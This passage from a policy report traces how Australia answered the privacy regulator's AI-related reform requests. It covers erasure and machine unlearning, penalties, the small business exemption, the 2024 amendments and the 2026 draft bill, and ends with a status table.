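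Proposal 18.3 would let people ask an organisation to erase any of their personal information. The organisation would also have to pass the request on to any third party that had supplied or received the information, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort. Under the 2023 law, organisations had to destroy or de-identify information they no longer needed, but they decided when that was. According to iTnews' *Gov stalls on some privacy reforms with conditional support*, Google and Meta had opposed a right to erasure in 2022 because they used marketing information to support free services.

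### Erasure after training

A company can delete a customer's record from a database, but a model trained on that record is harder to correct. Training uses many records to adjust a very large number of numerical values, so no separate part of the model holds that customer's information, though the model may still retain it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the European Union's privacy regulators. A report in its *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025) compares models to lossy compression, which keeps an imperfect copy of the original, and notes that they often memorise training data. A chatbot could therefore reproduce someone's address after its developer had deleted the source file.

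The most reliable remedy is to remove the record and retrain the model from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have looked for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning. One method divides the training data into groups and trains a smaller model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of those models. According to Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026), existing methods are not yet suitable for routine use in large production systems. Another difficulty, according to *Models in the dark* by Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), is that other developers may have built new models from the original, and these are hard to trace.

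The OAIC did not discuss any of this, but the Review's Proposal 18.6 would excuse an organisation from erasing data where that is technically impossible or unreasonable. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, writes that in practice privacy teams delete the source data and exclude the person from future training, but do not retrain existing models. Kota calls this the most honest answer available, and acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested it.

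That approach is reasonable for the bank, because one applicant among many thousands barely affects its model and her record will be missing when the bank next retrains it. It is much less satisfactory for a chatbot that can still repeat someone's address, because the harm continues after the company has complied. A broad exception could also reward developers for building systems from which personal information cannot be removed. The 2026 draft partly addresses this by requiring organisations to take reasonable steps before relying on the exception. The Attorney-General's Department thought that a company that had deliberately made access impossible would be unlikely to qualify for a matching exception to access requests.

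### Penalties, powers and resources

In 2023, the Act's main civil penalty applied to "serious or repeated" interferences with privacy. Suppose the bank used the marriage inference for a month, on 300 applicants, before removing it. If a court considered this neither serious nor repeated, that penalty would not apply.

Proposal 25.1 would add a middle tier of penalties for interferences with privacy that are not serious, and a lower tier for administrative breaches, where the regulator could issue an infringement notice for a set amount. Proposal 25.2 would clarify what "serious" may include, such as breaches that involve sensitive information, large groups or vulnerable people. An AI system that repeats an error across a whole customer base could easily meet that description.

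Proposal 25.3 would give the OAIC the standard federal powers to investigate possible breaches of civil penalty provisions. The Australian Government considered the existing power to enter premises inadequate. Better powers would help in AI cases, where the company under investigation is often the only source of the training data and records of past decisions.

The OAIC said it would need "sufficient resourcing" to use the new tools, but it did not name a sum. The Review had proposed studying an industry levy and a fund for litigation costs, but the OAIC cited neither. Funding matters particularly for the fairness test, because it becomes clearer only as the regulator publishes guidance and brings cases.

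### Businesses outside the Act

Nearly all of these duties would bind only APP entities, which leaves out most businesses below the $3 million turnover threshold. An online shop with a turnover of $2 million could use an AI tool it had bought to set personalised prices without a PIA or any duty to be fair. Removing the threshold would therefore bring more AI users under the Act than any other proposal.

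The OAIC mentioned proposal 6.1 only in footnote 8, where it noted that the Review had made the proposal but did not argue for it. Under the Review's conditions, the government would first have to study the effect on small businesses, develop support for them, decide on a proportionate way for them to comply, and make sure they were ready.

The OAIC did not mention the separate exemption for private employers' records about current and former staff. DISR had listed software that evaluates employees as an example of medium-risk AI. Even if Parliament had adopted every reform the OAIC listed, the exemption would have kept much of that software outside the Act.

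### The requests for reform

The numbering continues from the six requests in the previous section.

| No. | Proposal | Duty or change sought | Who would be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.1 | Handle personal information only in ways that are fair and reasonable | All APP entities |
| 8 | 13.1 | Complete a PIA before any high privacy risk activity | All APP entities; agencies already had a similar duty |
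| 9 | 15.1 | Record the purposes for handling information, including new ones | All APP entities |
| 10 | 15.2 | Make a senior employee responsible for privacy | All APP entities |
| 11 | 10.1, 10.2 | Give clearer notices that cover high-risk uses | All APP entities |
| 12 | 18.1 | Explain on request what the organisation has done with a person's information | All APP entities |
| 13 | 18.2 (not cited by number) | Answer objections in writing, with reasons | All APP entities |
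| 14 | 18.3 | Erase personal information on request, with exceptions | All APP entities |
| 15 | 25.1, 25.2 | Face penalties for less serious breaches, infringement notices and a clearer definition of "serious" | APP entities that break the rules |
| 16 | 25.3 | Submit to stronger investigation powers | Those under investigation for civil penalties |
| 17 | None cited | Give the OAIC enough resources to enforce the Act | The federal government |
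| 18 | 6.1 (described in a footnote only) | Comply with the Act regardless of turnover | Businesses exempt because of their turnover |

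## What the government did with each request

The government replied to the Privacy Act Review on 28 September 2023 and to DISR's AI consultation on 17 January 2024. The second reply, known as the interim response, relied on the first for most of what it offered on privacy. The government had therefore already answered most of the OAIC's requests in September.

### The reply to the Privacy Act Review

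The government fully agreed to 38 of the Review's 116 proposals and agreed in principle to most of the others. The OAIC's requests rested on thirteen of the 116. The government fully agreed to three of these, a slightly smaller share than for the rest. The three cover the new penalties (25.1 and 25.2) and the stronger investigation powers (25.3). It agreed only in principle to the other ten, which included every new duty on businesses and every new right for individuals.

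For those ten, the Attorney-General's Department would consult the affected organisations and work out the costs before advising on "whether and how" to proceed. Information Age's *Govt kicks Privacy Act can down the road* noted that the government gave no timeline for removing the small business exemption. Some of the 38 proposals the government fully agreed to did not commit it to a new law either. One was to consult on a criminal offence, and another was for the OAIC to continue writing guidance on new technologies.

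The government accepted much of the OAIC's reasoning. It said that relying only on notice and consent may place an unrealistic burden on people, and that a fair and reasonable test would help protect them when organisations use their information in AI. It also agreed that regulators should keep cooperating on enforcement and noted DP-REG's work, but added nothing to that existing arrangement.

The labels were a poor guide to what happened next, as the four proposals DISR picked out in its discussion paper show. The government agreed to both proposals on automated decisions, but Parliament has enacted only the one about privacy policies (19.1). The right to ask how a decision was made (19.3) is in neither the 2024 amendments nor the 2026 draft bill. Yet the draft bill contains a qualified version of the opt-out from targeted advertising (20.3), which the government had noted but not agreed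 to.

### The interim response

In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), the Australian Government accepted part of the OAIC's case and rejected part. It listed privacy reform first among its existing work to strengthen laws that would help with known AI harms, and promised to consider further suggestions for strengthening those laws. But it concluded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", and that the speed and scale of AI might require a specific response.

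The government decided to consider mandatory guardrails, which would be binding duties for those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. These might cover testing, transparency and accountability. The government left open whether to introduce them by amending existing laws or creating "a new dedicated legislative framework". The OAIC had wanted the government to strengthen existing laws before considering a separate regime, but the government chose to do both at the same time.

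The government gave a narrower answer to the OAIC's request to avoid duplicate duties. It said it would "look to leverage existing requirements" where high-risk settings already had mandatory guardrails. This could help a medical device maker that already had to test its products, but it would have done little for a bank, which had no general duty to carry out privacy impact assessments that the government could build on.

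At this stage, the government came closer to meeting DP-REG's request for oversight before release. Its options included testing before and after release, possibly by independent experts. A duty to test is weaker than a regulator's power to check a product, but both apply before the product can harm anyone.

The government offered little on coordination between regulators. It reported that many submissions wanted a cohesive "whole-of-government" approach, promised to work with the states and territories, and set up a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails. These steps didn't give the privacy, consumer and online safety regulators a new way to divide up cases or share evidence. The OAIC had also asked for international interoperability in privacy law. The government instead said that Australia's AI rules should be interoperable with global processes.

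### Whether the OAIC made the difference

The interim response matches the submission most clearly in a sentence about privacy impact assessments. The government cited its in-principle agreement to require them from non-government bodies as one of the initiatives linked to its work on guardrails. This sentence would probably have appeared without the OAIC's submission, because the Privacy Act Review had proposed the requirement in February 2023, six months before the OAIC wrote to DISR, and the government had agreed to it in principle that September.

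The published result doesn't show how much effect the OAIC's submission had, because others held the same views. The government said that industry groups preferred strengthening existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act. Besides receiving written submissions, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

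The request to "leverage existing requirements" is slightly more likely to have had influence, because it concerned the design of DISR's own scheme, but DISR had already raised the problem of duplication in question 18. The OAIC probably influenced privacy reform more through the Review, where it had already pressed the Attorney-General's Department for a fairness duty. When that department published its draft bill in 2026, it credited feedback from the Review and the 2024 reforms, with about 900 written submissions across the process.

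### The guardrails and the National AI Plan

In September 2024, DISR proposed ten guardrails, including risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. One would have required organisations to show that a high-risk system complied with the others before putting it on the market. DISR offered three ways to make the guardrails law: amend existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law and adapt existing laws to it, or pass an AI Act covering the whole economy. The sector-by-sector option was closest to what the OAIC had asked for in 2023.

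In December 2025, the government's National AI Plan dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators instead. A new AI Safety Institute would support them and assess emerging AI systems, but would not be a regulator itself. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended in August 2025 that the government pause the guardrails until it had reviewed the gaps in existing law. That advice was more recent than the OAIC's and much closer to the decision.

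The plan appears to adopt the OAIC's argument that existing law should come first, but the OAIC had also asked for that law to be strengthened. When the government abandoned the guardrails, Parliament had passed only the first part of the privacy reforms. A bank using AI to decide loans therefore faced neither the AI duties that DISR had proposed nor most of the privacy duties that the OAIC wanted. Dropping the guardrails also removed the proposal closest to DP-REG's request for checks before release. The OAIC had asked the government to streamline AI and privacy duties, but without the guardrails there was little to streamline.

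### The 2024 amendments

Parliament passed the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act in November 2024. Hall & Wilcox's *Privacy Act reforms* lists stronger enforcement powers and a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy among the Act's main changes. The OAIC had asked DISR for stronger enforcement powers but not for the right to sue.

The Act met the OAIC's requests on penalties in full. It created both new tiers of penalties, with the middle tier's maximum initially set at $3.3 million for a company. It removed the word "repeated" from the main penalty and listed matters that a court may consider when deciding whether a breach is serious. If the bank in the earlier example broke the Act by using its marriage inference, the regulator could now seek a penalty without proving that the breach was serious. The Act also gave the OAIC the standard federal investigation powers.

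The government also partly met the request for interoperability. It can now list countries whose privacy laws are substantially similar to Australia's, which makes it easier for companies to send personal information there.

The automated-decision disclosures that start on 10 December 2026 came from DISR's four proposals rather than the OAIC's main requests, and they do not explain individual decisions. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require federal bodies to explain such decisions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill covers only government decisions, so it would not help the bank's applicant.

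The 2024 Act left out the fair and reasonable test, the PIA duty, the new individual rights and the end of the small business exemption. The Attorney-General's Department kept consulting on some of the proposals the government had agreed to in principle. Small business was one of the main subjects.

### The 2026 draft bill

Michelle Rowland, the Attorney-General, released a draft bill containing a second set of reforms for comment on 31 August 2026. In *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's portfolio, 2026), she presented the fair and reasonable test and a right to erasure as two of its main features. Consultation closed on 18 September. The Attorney-General's Department described the bill as "subject to further consideration by government". The draft has no commencement dates and is not binding.

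The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) would allow an organisation to collect, use or disclose personal information only if doing so is lawful and "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". The organisation would have to consider seven factors, none of them decisive on its own. Two of these, transparency and genuine choice, were not separate factors in the Review's version. The draft also replaces the Review's test of whether an organisation reasonably needs the information for its functions with whether the handling relates to them. This is easier to satisfy, although a separate factor is whether less information would be enough.

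More significantly, the test would replace the existing limits on new uses. The home insurer would no longer generally need its customers' consent to reuse old claims for an unrelated purpose. It would instead have to show that the new use was fair and reasonable, and consent would be only one way of giving customers a choice. Selling customers' information to employers would still generally require consent, because the draft has a separate rule on trading personal information.

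The insurer's fraud model might be exempt from the fairness test. The draft exempts uses that an organisation reasonably believes are necessary to act on suspected unlawful activity. The Attorney-General's Department says this may cover proactive monitoring for fraud before anyone has identified a specific case. The insurer would still need a reason to suspect fraud and a reasonable belief that the monitoring was necessary. Whether that belief was reasonable would depend on the circumstances, including whether the monitoring was proportionate and whether a less intrusive method existed. The exemption would therefore bring back some of the fairness test, but its limits are harder for a customer to see.

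**Gaps in the definitions.** The draft does more to meet the OAIC's request to close privacy gaps in the Act. A person could be identifiable without being named if the information lets an organisation single her out. The retailer that raised the price of a fridge for an unknown shopper could no longer defend itself by saying it didn't know who she was. Treating AI inferences as collected information would close another gap.

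Properly de-identified data would stay outside the Act, so another company could still do what I-MED did with its patients' scans. The draft would make organisations consider destroying information they no longer need before choosing to de-identify it, and regularly check that their de-identification methods still work. These duties address the risk of re-identification but would not give patients a say in whether a company trains AI on their data.

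**Erasure.** The OAIC had supported a right that applied to every organisation under the Act. The draft limits it to "large digital platforms", which are online services that meet at least one of two thresholds:

- the service's business group had worldwide revenue of at least $500 million in the previous financial year
- the service had an average of at least 2.5 million monthly users in Australia that year

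The government could add other online services by regulation. A customer of the home insurer, with its $50 million turnover, would normally have no right to erasure, but a person whose address appears in a popular chatbot's training data could probably have it erased unless that was technically impossible. The platform would not have to pass her request on to the companies that had supplied or received her information, although the Review had proposed that requirement.

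**Notices and other rights.** The draft would require collection notices to be clear, current and concise, as the OAIC wanted. But notices would only have to state the fact and circumstances of the collection and the purposes for which the organisation intends to use or disclose the information. The draft also drops the proposed warning about high-risk uses. Shorter notices are easier to read, but a bank, for example, would no longer have to use them to tell applicants where to find out about their rights.

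The draft contains no general right to an explanation or to a reasoned answer to an objection, and no duty to record purposes or to make a senior employee responsible for privacy. It would change the rules for small businesses that trade in personal information, but keep the $3 million threshold. The online shop with a turnover of $2 million could still set prices with AI without passing the fairness test, unless it traded in its customers' information or fell under another exception.

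**The regulator's workload.** The department also described measures to help the OAIC work more efficiently, although the draft does not yet include their wording. People would generally have to complain to the organisation first and give it 60 days to respond. The OAIC could require anyone able to help an investigation to give reasonable assistance, such as access to a computer system, which would be useful in AI cases. These measures might reduce the OAIC's costs, but they would not provide the money it had asked for. In 2023 the government agreed in principle to study industry funding and a litigation fund.

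### One request from start to finish

The PIA duty is a good test of the government's response because both the privacy and AI portfolios took it up. When the OAIC wrote to DISR in August 2023, a bank planning an automated lending model had no general duty to carry out a PIA, although a federal agency with a similar project did.

In September 2023 the government agreed in principle that the bank should have the same duty and that the OAIC should publish examples of activities that would generally need a PIA. It repeated its agreement in the January 2024 interim response, as part of its plans to prevent harm from AI. By then, both sides of government supported the request.

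The guardrails that DISR proposed in September 2024 would have required organisations to manage the risks of high-risk AI, including risks to people's rights. To comply, a bank might have had to do much of the work of a privacy impact assessment (PIA). Parliament amended the Privacy Act two months later without requiring PIAs, and the government dropped the guardrails in December 2025, so neither reform made such an assessment compulsory for banks.

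The Bunnings ruling of February 2026, which required a formal risk assessment, also created some pressure to carry out privacy impact assessments (PIAs). A cautious bank would take it as a reason to assess its lending model too. But the ruling concerned one company's use of a particularly intrusive technology and did not set a general rule about when a PIA is compulsory.

The 2026 draft bill does not include a duty to conduct a privacy impact assessment (PIA), and the Attorney-General's Department did not explain the omission in its consultation paper. The fairness test would make the bank consider the risk of harm and whether it could use less information, as a PIA would. But the bank would not have to record its answers in a formal document before launch or send that document to the OAIC. If the marriage inference later harmed an applicant, an investigator might have to reconstruct what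 the bank had considered.

### The position in December 2026

In the table, "enacted" means Parliament has passed the change, and "drafted" means it is in the 2026 draft bill. "Agreed only" means the government supported the request, fully or in principle, but has neither enacted nor drafted it. "Absent" means the government has not agreed to, drafted or enacted the request. Requests 1 to 5 and 7 to 18 came from the OAIC, and request 6 came from DP-REG.

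| No. | Request | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strengthen existing laws before considering a separate AI regime | Enacted in part | Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024; the government considered AI guardrails at the same time, then dropped them |
| 2 | Close privacy gaps through the Privacy Act | Drafted in part | The draft covers AI inferences and people singled out without a name, but not de-identified data |
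| 3 | Streamline AI duties with privacy duties | Agreed only | The government promised to use existing requirements, then dropped the guardrails |
| 4 | Make privacy law interoperable at a high standard | Enacted in part | The government can list countries with similar laws |
| 5 | Provide for coordination between regulators | Agreed only | The government endorsed existing cooperation |
| 6 | Consider regulatory oversight before release | Absent | The government considered duties to test before release, then dropped them |
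| 7 | Fair and reasonable test | Drafted | The test would replace existing limits instead of adding to them |
| 8 | PIAs for high-risk activities | Agreed only | Neither the 2024 Act nor the draft includes the duty |
| 9 | Records of purposes | Agreed only | The draft has no general duty to keep them |
| 10 | Senior employee responsible for privacy | Agreed only | The draft omits this |
| 11 | Clearer notices that cover high-risk uses | Drafted in part | The draft requires clear wording but no warning about high-risk uses |
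| 12 | Explanations on request | Agreed only | The draft omits this |
| 13 | Reasoned answers to objections | Agreed only | The draft omits this |
| 14 | Erasure on request | Drafted in part | The right would apply only to large digital platforms |
| 15 | More penalty tiers and a clearer meaning of "serious" | Enacted | The 2024 Act made these changes |
| 16 | Stronger investigation powers | Enacted | The 2024 Act added them; the government has proposed more |
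| 17 | Enough resources for the OAIC | Agreed only | The government agreed in principle to study new funding models |
| 18 | End the small business exemption | Agreed only | The draft changes the rules on trading information but keeps the threshold |
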